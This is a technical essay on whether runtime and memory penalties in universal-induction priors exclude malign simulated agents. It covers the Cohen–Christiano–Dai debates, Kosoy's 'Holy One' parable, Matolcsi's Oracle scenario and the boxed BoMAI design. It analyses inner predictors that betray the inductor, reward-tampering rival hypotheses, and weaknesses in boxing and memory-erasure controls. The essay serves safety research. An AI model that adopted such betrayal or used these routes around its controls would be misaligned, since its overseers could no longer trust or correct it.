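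Cohen and Dai's disagreement came up again in 2025, between two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The first proposed an inductor that gives equal weight to every program of a fixed length that runs within a time limit, and defended it with the usual bound on total errors. The second replied that such a limit would normally exclude our own universe, because our physics takes so much computation. The inductor would then work only by searching a huge space of programs until something predicts well, and what it finds might be a second inductor with its own prior and possibly its own goals. The first commenter doubted this, since an inductor that runs some program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The second replied that in a moderately complex world, a description of the world can easily be longer than a description of an inductor,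 and offered about $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule out inner inductors with goals.

### How much A's speed is worth

Cohen's argument about speed is much weaker under S_Kt and S_Fast than under the prior it was made for. Suppose B has to run A through an interpreter that makes A run 100 times slower. Both speed priors penalize B by 6.6 bits for the slowdown, which is more than offset if B is 7 bits shorter than A under S_Kt, or 4 bits shorter under S_Fast. Under Cohen's prior, B's penalty in bits would be 100 times as large as A's.

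Dai and Christiano proposed building part of A into the attacker to reduce the slowdown. If one inner loop accounts for 99% of A's runtime, an attacker that contains this loop and interprets the rest is only about twice as slow as A, and its penalty falls from 6.6 bits to 1. Christiano was therefore right that a single loop can provide nearly all of the possible reduction. But the reduction is less than 6 bits, and a useful loop is unlikely to fit into 6 bits of code, so under S_Kt an attacker without the loop would have more weight than one with it.

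This undermines Cohen's scale for the mild priors. The scale excludes attackers if the runtime penalty is severe enough to push them towards the end where everything is built in, because attackers there are longer than A. S_Kt and S_Fast hardly push attackers in that direction, so a slow, short attacker can stay as it is.

For the same reason, it matters little under these priors whether the reference machine lets a program write new code and run it at full speed. On a machine that does, B has to invent A only once and then runs it at full speed. Suppose the invention takes 10^20 steps and A takes a billion steps for each observation. B is then about 17 bits behind A after a million observations, but less than a fifth of a bit behind after 10^12. On a machine where B must interpret the code it writes, which runs 100 times more slowly, the gap settles at 6.6 bits instead. Six or seven bits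 could decide a close contest, but the lengths of these programs are uncertain by hundreds or thousands of bits.

Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes an argument by Evan Hubinger that further weakens the appeal to speed. A fast program might work by searching for a predictor and then running it. Finding the fastest possible predictor could take longer than finding a slower one, so the program with the lowest total runtime may use a predictor that wastes steps an attacker could use. Cohen's comparison treats A as already available, but if a program has to find A, its runtime also includes the search.

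### Three programs compared

The lengths in the next table are assumed values, chosen close enough together that runtime can affect how the programs rank. The universe simulator is 3,000 bits long, as in the earlier example with u at 1,000 and n at 2,000. The penalties are in bits, and the program with the lowest penalty has the most weight. Under S_Fast, each bit of length counts twice.

| Program | Length (bits) | Steps | Cost under S_Kt | Cost under S_Fast |
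|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe simulator whose agents invent A | 3,000 | 10^120 | 3,399 | 6,399 |
| Compact attacker that invents A | 3,200 | 10^20 | 3,266 | 6,466 |
| Predictor A, written out in full | 3,600 | 10^15 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

The universal prior favours the universe simulator by 200 bits. Under S_Kt, the compact attacker overtakes it, as Dai predicted for a moderate runtime penalty, and leads by more than 130 bits. Under S_Fast, the universe simulator leads again by nearly 70 bits. Predictor A comes last in every case, although it is by far the fastest.

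With these step counts, a compact attacker outweighs the universe simulator only if its program is less than 332 bits longer under S_Kt, or less than 166 bits longer under S_Fast. Even 332 bits is only about 42 bytes, and a general reasoner might well need more than that beyond the length of a program that runs a simple universe. Dai's suggestion is therefore plausible for a steep penalty like Cohen's but much less certain for the two standard speed priors, under which simulating evolution may still get more weight than specifying a mind directly.

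Predictor A runs 100,000 times faster than the compact attacker, but this offsets only a small difference in length. A outweighs the attacker if it is less than 17 bits longer under S_Kt, or less than 8 bits longer under S_Fast. If A is shorter than the reasoner that would invent it, A outweighs the attacker under either prior and Cohen is right. A may be that short for a simple data source such as a thermometer. For a camera filming people at work, A probably has to be long, unless it is itself a reasoner.

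### Choosing one hypothesis or averaging over all

Cohen's design predicts with the single most probable hypothesis, so an attacker that ranks second has no influence on it. An inductor with S_Kt or S_Fast instead averages over all hypotheses. Suppose the attacker B is exactly as long as A but takes twice as many steps. S_Kt gives B half of A's weight, so if no other hypotheses remain, B determines a third of the averaged prediction. B would have to be a billion times slower than A to have a billionth of its weight. Cohen's claim that an attacker is at least somewhat slower than the predictor inside it could therefore be true and sufficient for Cohen's design but of almost no use to an inductor that averages.

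An averaging inductor is safer than a single-best inductor when the harmless weight is spread over many programs. Suppose an attacker holds 2% of the posterior, and a thousand slightly different harmless predictors share the other 98% about equally. Each harmless predictor then holds about 0.1%, so a single-best inductor takes its whole prediction from the attacker. The attacker can shift an averaging inductor's prediction by at most two percentage points.

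The two methods also differ in how many betrayals they allow. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano pointed out that a leading hypothesis loses weight whenever its prediction differs from the intended model's, so this can happen only finitely many times. That number can still be large, and Cohen had wanted a guarantee that did not depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. If hypotheses output definite bits and the true one starts with a weight of 2^−20, up to about a million others can start with more. Each of them could take the lead, betray the inductor once and drop out. If the inductor instead follows the weighted majority, every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so it can make at most 20. Cohen noted that predicting with the best hypothesis approaches full averaging in the limit, but a malign hypothesis would act before then, while the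 two methods still differ.

### Kosoy's claim

A compact attacker deceives the inductor to further its own goals. Kosoy's review beneath Xu's essay describes how an inductor that honestly tries to predict what it will see can predict wrongly without being deceived.

Kosoy explains it with a story. Wizards in a land called Bayaria summon an enormously intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world from monsters. The Holy One has no memories but soon understands Bayaria's laws better than any of its scholars. But those laws don't explain why it finds itself being the Holy One rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea, so it develops "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilisations want. It can't work out any such universe's history in detail, but it can estimate statistics across many of them.

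The Holy One concludes that many civilisations would want to simulate a being in its position. They would store the simulation of its point of view in the simplest parts of their universe that they can control, so that the Holy One concludes it is in such a simulation. The simulation hypothesis explains why it finds itself being the Holy One much better than Bayaria's physics does. In one ending, it sets out to fulfil the simulators' wishes. In the other, it predicts how they will alter the simulation, after which the world would no longer follow its apparent laws.

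The second ending is the relevant one for an inductor. The Holy One never runs the simulators' universe and has no motive to mislead anyone. It reports an intervention because it expects to observe one. If it is wrong and Bayaria is real, its prediction still serves the civilisations it was thinking about. Cohen's contrast between "predict" and "predict, then betray" does not help here, because the program contains only "predict".

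According to Kosoy, the attack needs three conditions: a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the inductor's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology. The prior doesn't have to ignore runtime, so Kosoy thinks the attack can apply to speed priors. Both S_Kt and S_Fast satisfy the first condition, as any useful prior must.

Kosoy calls the second condition "cartesianism" and calls the rule connecting a universe to one observer a "bridge rule". Malign hypotheses can specify this rule more simply. Speed priors are cartesian too, because they rank programs by whether they print the inductor's data. Wyeth came to a similar view in 2025. A Solomonoff inductor does not expect to be running on a computer, so finding itself inside a robot would surprise it and might lead it to accept strange explanations. Wyeth compares this to reasoning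 from "I think" to the existence of a God who takes a personal interest in thinking beings.

An inductor could avoid the third condition by being too weak to reason about other universes. Kosoy considers it very dangerous to rely on this weakness, because the protection disappears as the inductor becomes more capable.

### Where the runtime penalty falls

Whether a speed prior affects the Holy One's reasoning depends on what the prior ranks. S_Kt ranks programs, and one of them could be a reasoner like the Holy One. The prior penalizes such a reasoner for the steps it takes, whatever it thinks about. If it uses 10^20 steps to estimate the wishes of a civilisation whose universe would take 10^120 steps to compute, it loses 66 bits rather than the 399 it would lose for computing that universe. It competes with other short, fast predictors for weight, but its beliefs about simulators don't affect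 its weight until it acts on them. The danger then depends on how many of the leading reasoners use a cartesian prior in their own thinking, which neither Kosoy nor anyone else in the thread tries to estimate.

An inductor that cannot run all these programs could instead reason directly about the weights that S_Kt would give them. It should subtract 399 bits for the simulators' universe, but about as much for an unsimulated universe of the same size, so the penalty gives it little reason to think that its world is real. If its world appears to follow quantum physics and its reference machine is classical, the penalty could even heavily favour simulation, because a classical civilisation that fakes the results of a few experiments takes far less computation than a quantum universe that produces them.

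### Doubts about metacosmology

One commenter replied to Kosoy that this was a strange way to fail. They found it hard to imagine believing any argument of this kind with more than 95% confidence, because they would always have some further doubt about whether metacosmology was a sensible thing to think about. Kosoy attributed this reaction to a lack of actual knowledge of metacosmology, and said people would take it more seriously if it alone explained the exact values of physical constants.

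The commenter also asked why a careful general reasoner would accept the conclusion when Kosoy, who is one, does not. Kosoy answered that the simulation hypothesis is persuasive for the Holy One, whose decisions matter to distant civilisations, but much less so for a milkmaid, whom they have no reason to imitate. People could therefore be right, from their own point of view, to reject the hypothesis even though their inductor accepts it.

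A simple safeguard would be to stop the system whenever its hypotheses or motives conflict. Kosoy objected that small conflicts are always present, so a system that stopped for each one would never act. If the system ignores hypotheses below some probability, it may ignore the true one, because a malign hypothesis can be astronomically more probable than the true one from a Cartesian point of view.

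Kosoy prefers to solve this by removing bridge rules. In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a framework for doing so called infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022). Its hypotheses describe a world that contains the reasoner, instead of a stream of data with no specified source. Kosoy claims that malign hypotheses then lose their astronomical advantage in complexity, so a probability threshold could work, but does not claim that the framework eliminates malign hypotheses.

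Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one advantage of malign hypotheses, but doubted that it solves the problem. A threshold is useless once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the harmless hypothesis has to come within about 30 bits of them. Kosoy asked what would keep it further away. Without bridge rules, only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and it isn't clear what a malign hypothesis would explain about them that the true one does not. Christiano did not address this in his next reply, and instead argued for a system that chooses actions by their expected consequences and uses induction only to help with this. Malign hypotheses might dominate such a system's expectations about its own experiences without dominating its view of what matters.

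### Is an exploitable inductor wasting its resources?

Christiano's main reply to Kosoy is that an inductor should be as intelligent as its resources allow, so one that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself has used them badly. Deleting the malign hypotheses would only make it less capable. He expects the problem not to matter in realistic cases, because people have other reasons to avoid building an inductor so much weaker than the agents inside its prior.

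An inductor that enumerates programs is an especially bad use of a large computer, and its hypotheses can be far more efficient than it is. The speed prior provides an extreme example. The compact attacker in the table has an S_Kt penalty of 3,266 bits, so Schmidhuber's schedule FAST first completes it in phase 3,267, after roughly 2^3267 steps, although the attacker itself needs only about 2^66. Anyone with that much computing power who had the attacker's methods could run them about 2^3200 times.

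In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist doubted that one element of a search could understand the search well enough to steer it, since people could then consult that element instead of searching. A commenter agreed that a malign hypothesis has to use a more efficient algorithm than the inductor, and that a perfectly efficient inductor would rule this out, but argued that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ in efficiency. The commenter compared a hypothesis to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without recreating the government.

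Kosoy replied to Christiano that the inductor need not run the attacker. It instead reasons about what an attacker would do, as the Holy One does, which Kosoy argued is not wasteful. Christiano agreed that this was better and no longer completely pathological, but he still thought it was a poor way to learn about the world. He argued that an inductor reasoning about agents who are themselves reasoning about the world could do better by learning what those agents have learned and applying it directly.

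Kosoy then asked about a hypothetical case with real evidence for simulators, in which the best explanation for the value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, was that simulators like to simulate worlds with that value. Kosoy argued that it would surely be rational to think about the simulators in that case. Christiano did not dispute the example and returned to discussing systems that judge policies by their consequences.

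Kosoy's argument is stronger on the narrow question of waste. Estimating what a civilisation would want can take far less computation than simulating it, and the computation is not wasted if the estimate improves predictions. Christiano's objection still limits where the attack is likely. Reasoning about simulators doesn't improve predictions while the ordinary laws of the world predict every observation, so an inductor under pressure to save computation might not do it. That protection fails on an important prediction that the inductor has never had to get right before, which is also where a compact attacker would stop behaving well.

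### The argument without a prior over programs

Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) presents a scenario without universal induction. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. During a crisis with a neighbouring alien civilisation, people ask it whether their President will approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and whether the President will approve if they give in to the aliens' demands. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice.

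But the Oracle considers that it may be in a simulation. A short simulation that contains only an Oracle and its observations takes little compute, so there could be millions of simulated decisions for each real decision of this importance. Someone might create these simulations to influence Oracles in real worlds. The Oracle estimates which values are common among civilisations able to run such simulations, and finds them closer to the aliens' values than to ours. It concludes that the simulators will show it an approving President if it recommends surrender and a disapproving one if it recommends war, so it predicts that surrender will turn out better.

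In Matolcsi's account, the Solomonoff version of the argument changes two details. The simulators live in a universe with a short description rather than in a large universe, and they need only one simulation, in a place that is easy to describe, rather than millions. In both versions, the Oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what else exists, not carry out universal induction.

If this is right, the argument doesn't need the part that a runtime penalty addresses. The penalty could help only by making simulations less probable than real worlds, and Matolcsi's simulations are the kind it would affect least. Simulating one Oracle and its observations takes much less computation than simulating a planet, let alone a galaxy. In the post, a farmer on one of the galaxy's border worlds objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an Oracle, and the Oracle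 replies that the argument is good but assumes the farmer exists.

Critics focused on the simulators' values. Some argued that living in a simulation is compatible with any goals the simulators might have, so an Oracle could learn nothing about what they want. Matolcsi replied that an Oracle with a lot of computing power would learn something, and that a small bias is enough. Whatever their values, the simulators would also all gain if we handed power to an AI that worked out the distribution of simulators' values and then served it. Wyeth, commenting before the change of mind in 2025, thought the arguments were too informal to show that such considerations apply to anyone. But he considered Matolcsi's version a correct generalisation, and liked that it made clear how little the original depends on reliable calculations of program length. Matolcsi still found the standard argument that we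 probably live in a simulation strong, but called the rest "pretty speculative" and thought it probably has no practical importance in the near future.

Matolcsi blames the failure mainly on asking the Oracle for probabilities. A decision can affect large parts of a universe if it is made in a real world, but almost nothing if it is made in a small simulation, so people who care about the consequences should give the real case much more weight than its probability alone would justify. An Oracle that reports what it is most likely to observe leaves out this difference in consequences, even if its probabilities are correct.

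Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether a better decision theory could solve the problem. One suggested that an agent could refuse to act on the wishes of anyone who simulates it in order to influence it, which would remove the reason to simulate it. Another replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can choose anything, and that this model comes from the prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis looks like any other belief about how the world works. An inductor that only predicts can't adopt a policy of refusal, so the people who use its predictions would have to adopt one, without being able to see which hypothesis a prediction came from.

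## Whether a steeper penalty would exclude attackers

S_Kt penalizes an attacker that runs 100,000 times as long as a direct predictor by only 17 extra bits. One remedy is to penalize time more heavily. A prior could multiply the logarithmic penalty by a number k, which makes a program's weight 2^(−|p|) / t^k. S_Kt has k = 1, and S_Fast, which counts length twice, ranks programs as if k were ½. Alternatively, a prior could add a fixed penalty for every step, which makes the weight 2^(−|p|) × β^t for some constant β between zero and one.

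The table shows how many bits shorter an attacker's program must be to match a direct predictor that takes 10^15 steps, if the two predict equally well. With β = 0.999, the penalty is about 0.00144 bits per step.

| Attacker's runtime (steps) | k = 1 (S_Kt) | k = 100 | Fixed price, β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| 10^17 | 6.6 | 664 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| 10^20 | 17 | 1,661 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
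| 10^120 | 349 | 34,880 | 1.4 × 10^117 |

The logarithmic penalties depend on the ratio between the two runtimes, while the fixed penalty per step depends on the difference. An attacker that is 1% slower than the predictor must be 0.014 bits shorter to compensate under S_Kt, and 1.4 bits shorter when k is 100. Under the fixed penalty per step, it must be 14 billion bits shorter, which is impossible unless the predictor is longer than that. Cohen's argument that an attacker must be slower than the predictor it runs therefore matters much more under a fixed penalty per step.

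Multiplying the logarithm of runtime by a constant k is less effective when the direct predictor is long. In an earlier example, the direct predictor was a million bits long and the universe simulator was 982,000 bits shorter, so k would have to be about 2,800 to cancel the simulator's advantage. For a compact attacker that is 3,200 bits long and takes 10^20 steps, k would have to be about 60,000. Every doubling of runtime would then add 60,000 bits to the penalty, both for attackers and for accurate models of processes that take many steps to compute.

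A fixed penalty per step of runtime has a worse problem, because the total penalty grows as fast as the data. A hypothesis that treats each binary observation as a fair coin toss loses one bit per observation. At β = 0.999, a predictor that uses more than about 700 steps per observation loses more than that from the runtime penalty alone, so it never overtakes the coin-toss hypothesis.

### A limit on steps per episode

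*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) avoids this problem by penalizing a hypothesis according to its speed limit instead of its total runtime. Its design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is the one Cohen, Christiano and Dai debated in 2019. In each episode, BoMAI shows text to an operator in a sealed room, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI chooses the text that should earn the most reward in the current episode if its most probable hypothesis is true.

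Each hypothesis combines a Turing machine with a limit of ℓ steps per episode. Its prior weight is proportional to

S^(−2−ε) × (c₁S)^(−c₂S) × β^ℓ

where S is the number of states in the machine's rule table. There are (c₁S)^(c₂S) machines with S states, so the middle factor divides weight equally among machines of the same size. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the type of machine, and ε is a small positive number that lowers the weight of large machines slightly further. The last factor is the runtime penalty.

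The penalty applies to ℓ once, however many episodes follow. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai worked out that gains in accuracy therefore add up from episode to episode while the penalty stays the same, so the most accurate hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior weight even if β is tiny. Cohen wanted this property. An ordinary speed prior gives zero probability to every infinite sequence, including the true one. An inductor that averages over hypotheses can still predict well with such a prior, but Cohen could not get a guarantee of this for an inductor that picks a single hypothesis.

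### What the theorem proves

The runtime penalty in BoMAI addresses a narrower problem than simulated agents. Under the intended hypothesis, the reward is the number the operator types. Under a rival hypothesis, it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory, which someone outside the room could later alter. An agent that believed the rival would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging such tampering. The two hypotheses predict the same rewards until someone tampers with the memory, so data from before then cannot distinguish them.

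Cohen and colleagues distinguish the intended hypothesis from its rival by speed. At the end of randomly chosen episodes, the procedure erases the operator's memory of the episode, so nothing from the room can influence the outside world. The rival has to compute outside events before it can output a reward, so it must compute a future in which the operator either remembers or forgets before that is determined. If that future does not happen, it must go back. The intended hypothesis can delay computing outside events until the operator's memory has been either erased or kept. The rival therefore needs more steps per episode on average, and a small enough β makes the penalty for those steps larger than any advantage the rival has from being shorter.

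A hypothesis is "benign" if its reward does not depend on anything outside the room that the episode's actions can affect. The theorem states that if β is below some threshold and hypotheses also get a large enough one-time allowance of steps, then with probability one the leading hypothesis is always benign after some episode.

The proof needs four assumptions. The first two are that the possibilities BoMAI considers include the true environment and the policy of a human who sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions. The third is that the rival's wrong guesses waste at least a constant number of steps. The fourth is that a hypothesis that matches the data can be described in a short sentence only as simulating some feature of the real world.

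The fourth is the Natural Prior Assumption, which Cohen and colleagues renamed "No Grue" in the May 2019 version. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green before some date and blue afterwards, and asked why people don't expect green things to turn out grue. Under the assumption, a hypothesis that runs noticeably different subroutines at different times, or for different actions, has less prior weight than one that uses a single subroutine throughout. Cohen and colleagues argue that a machine needs more states to switch between subroutines efficiently.

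This assumption would rule out simulated agents who predict honestly and later deviate, so the theorem assumes most of what Dai and Christiano disputed. As Xu argued, the program for such agents need not contain a switch. Cohen replied in the thread that deciding when to switch takes time even in the rare cases where it takes no extra code, so the May version requires the assumption to hold only when β is sufficiently small. Cohen also admitted that this intuition seemed less likely to extend to hypotheses nobody had thought of yet.

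### Before the limit

"Asymptotically" means that the theorem doesn't specify when BoMAI becomes benign and, as Christiano noted, allows simulated aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times. Dai asked for a bound on how long BoMAI would take to become benign, but Cohen had none. Dai also noted that a single malign episode could be a disaster.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that a guarantee with probability one is unlikely to arise by accident, so the same pressures probably favour BoMAI from the start. BoMAI should also learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, before it understands the outside world well enough to make plans there. Dai thought this reasoning misleading if aliens could control the leading hypothesis in the meantime.

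Cohen considered letting a human choose every action until the dangerous period was over, so that the runtime penalty would have time to demote rival hypotheses that track the computer's memory. But this would also delay BoMAI's learning to predict its own choices accurately, since those predictions can't be tested until BoMAI acts. Cohen thought any remaining danger would come from confusion, as with a self-driving car that misreads the road, but conceded that failing to think of a worse example was weak evidence.

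Another gap is that BoMAI's prior does not penalize a one-time allowance of n steps. The theorem requires n to be large enough for the intended hypothesis to start its simulation. If that means computing our universe from its beginning, n must be around 10^120 by Lloyd's estimate, and a universe simulator of similar size also starts up without penalty. If n were much smaller, the simulator would need an enormous ℓ and would have practically no weight.

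Even if the penalty ignores start-up steps, it still applies to the steps a universe simulator takes in every episode. By Lloyd's formula, running a universe like ours for one more hour takes about 2 × 10^106 steps, so a penalty of even 10^−100 bits per step would add over two million bits. Agents in the simulated universe could avoid this only if their program stopped simulating that universe and kept just the predictor they had designed. From then on, the program would incur the same penalty for its steps as a compact attacker.

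### Storing predictions in advance

In the first version of the prior, the weight of a Turing machine depended on the length of the shortest program that prints the machine's description. The prior did not penalize that program's runtime, and Christiano saw that a hypothesis could avoid the penalty if its computation was done there.

Christiano assumed that the intended physics takes at least 10^15 steps per episode because it has to simulate a human. With β = 0.999, the intended hypothesis then loses a factor of about exp(10^12), or 1.4 × 10^12 bits. Another program could contain the same physics and an instruction to compute the predictions for the first N episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and build them into the new machine as a table. The table would be enormous, but its size adds no penalty because only the program that generates it counts. The finished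 machine looks up each prediction in a few steps.

This program is longer than the physics alone by a constant plus the number of bits needed to specify N. A number like 10^100 takes very few bits to specify, so the program avoids nearly all of the runtime penalty for 10^100 episodes. The penalty starts to matter only when specifying N takes about as many bits as the table saves. Christiano put this point at the busy beaver number for programs of about a trillion bits.

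Until then, the prior behaves almost like the universal prior. A table can store simulated agents' predictions too, so these agents compete with the intended hypothesis on length alone. Christiano thought malign agents would probably take over during this period, which would last until long after BoMAI had become extremely capable.

Cohen agreed about the table, and recalled thinking about precomputation but not noticing how bad the problem was before the limit. Cohen put the chance that malign agents would dominate at "maybe 1⁄5", called that very high for practical purposes and conceded the point. The estimate was no higher partly because BoMAI uses only the leading hypothesis. Several groups of agents that together held a tenth or even a fiftieth of the weight might control an average over hypotheses, but they could not combine their weight to produce the leading one. Christiano did not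 think this helped much, because he expected the simplest hypothesis itself to contain such agents for most possible laws of physics.

Cohen then proposed to charge for the construction of the machine as well. If p is a program that prints the description s, the weight of s becomes

Σ 2^(−|p|) × β^(c × T(p)), summed over every p that prints s

where T(p) is the time p takes and c sets the price of construction relative to running. To see what c must be, suppose a table covers d episodes of ℓ steps each. If p could somehow know which actions BoMAI will take, it would need about dℓ steps to fill in the table. The table saves a charge of ℓ steps per episode, so it is not worth building if c × dℓ is greater than ℓ, or c is greater than 1/d. If p has to prepare for every sequence of actions, the work is larger by a factor of |A|^(md), where |A| is the number of possible actions and m the number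 of actions per episode. A far smaller c, just above |A|^(−md), is then enough.

Christiano added that p would also have to predict every random event in the observations, and that the work would grow exponentially with the amount of randomness. Cohen welcomed this but did not want a design that would fail in a deterministic world, and suggested β = 0.9 and c = 1/20. By the 1/d rule, storing predictions would then be worthwhile for at most about 20 episodes, even if p had every action in advance.

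The May version of the paper counts the machine's states instead of using this formula, which penalizes a large table because it needs many states. Cohen had earlier been wary of such a measure because it would give small universal machines most of the weight. A universal machine that reads random bits as its program behaves like an average over all programs, so the "single best hypothesis" could be another inductor with malign hypotheses of its own.

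### Looking for a β that is safe and useful

When β is very small, BoMAI predicts random bits, which are harmless but useless. Dai asked whether any β makes BoMAI both safe and intelligent enough to answer a question such as how to build a safe, unrestricted AI. Even if one exists, people could not find it by trial and error, because an error might be catastrophic. Cohen answered that one should start with a β that is too small and increase it. Dai replied that one would still need to know where the safe range ends to avoid overshooting it.

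The paper's appendix supports an estimate of one end of the range. Cohen and colleagues cautiously assume that the memory-tracking rival could reuse 90% of the computation from a wrong guess. If the procedure erases the operator's memory after half of the episodes, the rival's expected slowdown per episode is one fortieth of the steps needed to simulate what happens between episodes. For the rival's slowdown to cancel a length advantage of L bits, the intended hypothesis's own runtime penalty must be at least 40L bits. The intended hypothesis has to make up for that penalty by predicting better than crude, fast hypotheses.

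The next table extends this calculation to attackers with smaller slowdowns. It assumes an intended hypothesis that takes 10^15 steps per episode, an attacker that is a million bits shorter, and a gain of 10,000 bits per episode over a crude hypothesis with almost no runtime.

| Attacker's extra steps per episode | Largest safe β | Penalty for the intended hypothesis (bits) | Episodes needed to earn it back |
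|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^13 | 0.99999997 | 4 × 10^7 | 4,000 |
| 10^9 | 0.9993 | 10^12 | 10^8 |
| 1,000 | 2^−1000 | 10^18 | 10^14 |

At ten episodes a day, 4,000 episodes take a little over a year, and 10^8 take about 27,000 years. A useful β therefore exists if every attacker wastes a few per cent of its steps, but probably not if an attacker can run the predictor almost unchanged and use only a thousand steps to decide whether to betray the inductor.

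The paper's guarantee about learning is much weaker than the table. BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to a human, and the paper's upper bound on how much it does so is inversely proportional to the true environment's prior weight. With β = 0.999 and 10^15 steps per episode, the speed penalty multiplies this bound by exp(10^12), the same factor as in Christiano's objection. BoMAI might learn far sooner than the bound requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

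Dai also doubted that a small β would change anything except the pace. BoMAI would still move through increasingly accurate approximations, and each new one would give malign hypotheses another chance to lead. Cohen replied that the penalty only has to outweigh length when two hypotheses are equally accurate, and doesn't need to outweigh accuracy itself. The theorem provides one β that works against every memory-tracking rival, because no rival can save more bits than the intended hypothesis contains, and every rival wastes at least a fixed number of steps.

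That answer covers the final hypothesis but not the approximations that lead before it. Suppose an early approximation uses 10^9 steps per episode, and its attacker is again a million bits shorter and 2.5% slower. The attacker uses only 2.5 × 10^7 extra steps, so the penalty must be at least 0.04 bits per step. The later hypothesis with 10^15 steps would then have a penalty of 4 × 10^13 bits, a million times more than in the first row of the table. A β strict enough to protect the fast approximations therefore delays the slow, accurate ones for an extremely long time.

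Cohen argued informally that the approximations should be safe too. For an inductor limited to k steps, the best probabilities it could compute within that limit might take the place of the true probabilities in the theorem. BoMAI would then become benign, relative to that limit, much earlier. Cohen called this argument "shady", but added that if it failed under a safe β, BoMAI would be useless rather than dangerous.

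To speed up the process, Cohen proposed fixing β at a safe value and removing fast hypotheses. Once BoMAI has enough data for human-level performance to be possible, it would ignore every hypothesis that uses fewer than s steps per episode. It would multiply s by a constant greater than one after each episode, and stop once it reached human-level performance. Every remaining hypothesis is penalized for at least s steps, so that part of the penalty cancels and slow, accurate hypotheses no longer have to catch up with crude ones. Cohen assumed that a malign hypothesis takes more steps than the benign one that uses the same approximation of the world, by at least some constant factor, and inferred that some multiplier not close to one should be safe.

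This would fix the delay in the last example, but only if people stop raising s at the right time. If s rises above the runtime of a benign hypothesis, that hypothesis drops out while its slower malign counterpart remains. People would have to recognise human-level performance as soon as it appears, because even one extra episode could raise s too far if the multiplier is not close to one. Cohen said the proposal needed more careful thought.

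### Charging for memory

Cohen and colleagues eventually stopped penalizing hypotheses for computation time. The version published in February 2020 replaces the assumptions about wasted computation and grue-like hypotheses with a "Space Requirements Assumption", and no longer requires erasing the operator's memory. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) state that their safety result requires a prior that restricts how much information a hypothesis can store. They support the new assumption with an experiment.

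A steep penalty on memory would be very effective against hypotheses that simulate a universe like ours, which could hold 10^90 bits by Lloyd's estimate. The penalty would hardly affect a small automaton that runs for an extremely long time, since the program can reuse the same cells at every step. If agents could evolve in a small enough world, a memory penalty would favour them far more than a time penalty would.

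It would also help one of their rivals, Cohen's goal-free search for a fast approximation to our physics. A brute-force version of this search has almost no weight under a speed prior, but it needs little memory because it can test one candidate at a time and keep only the best. If it can also evaluate each candidate without much memory, it doesn't need any scientists. The approximation it finds could still be a reasoner with its own goals.

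### Minimal circuits

Cohen and colleagues connect their memory-limited prior to the minimum circuit size problem, the problem of finding the smallest circuit that produces a given table of outputs. A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate operates once per input, so a computation that takes more steps generally needs more gates.

Choosing the smallest circuit is the limiting case of a steep runtime penalty, because it removes the advantage of deriving an approximation instead of storing it. A circuit that derives an N-bit approximation from the laws of physics, as Christiano's simulated scientists do, needs gates for every step of the derivation, and writing out N bits takes at least N steps. Storing the finished N bits takes at most about N gates. Anything that does not depend on the input can therefore be computed beforehand and stored in the circuit, and the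 difficulty of that computation does not increase the size of the circuit needed.

In the earlier comparison, predictor A lost to the compact attacker because A's program was 400 bits longer. As a circuit, A would be roughly 100,000 times smaller than the attacker, because it takes roughly 1/100,000 as many steps. The attacker could also contain A, but it would need extra gates to decide when to betray the inductor. If those gates have never changed an output, deleting them leaves a smaller circuit that fits the data equally well.

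This is the best version of Cohen's argument. In the thread, Cohen was reassured that Christiano had independently considered whether minimal circuits exclude "optimization daemons" (hostile optimisers that arise inside a search). Christiano said that simulated agents might not win under such a penalty, but called it an open question whether the penalty avoids every problem of this kind. He thought that the only good arguments for safety through speed apply when length hardly matters, and that physics that takes more computation requires a larger penalty.

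The deletion argument depends on separating the attacker's decision about whether to be honest from its predictions. But a reasoner might use the same gates to plan and to predict, with no separate part to delete. Replacing its goal with accurate prediction would then shrink the circuit only if the new goal needed fewer gates. Also, the smallest circuit that has been right so far may be wrong on new inputs. With little data, it may do little more than store the past answers.

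Hubinger's argument, which Xu describes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, applies when the work cannot be done in advance. If the best prediction method depends on the input, a circuit may have to search for a method after the input arrives, and the gates for that search count towards its size.

Suppose a quick search takes 10^12 gates and finds a predictor that uses 1.01 billion gates per observation. A more thorough search takes twice as many gates and finds one that uses 1 billion. The thorough search saves 10 million gates per observation, so it needs 100,000 observations to make up for its extra 10^12 gates. For any shorter task, the smallest circuit uses the quick search and the wasteful predictor. The 10 million extra gates per observation could be harmless waste or part of a reasoner that is considering whether to betray the inductor.

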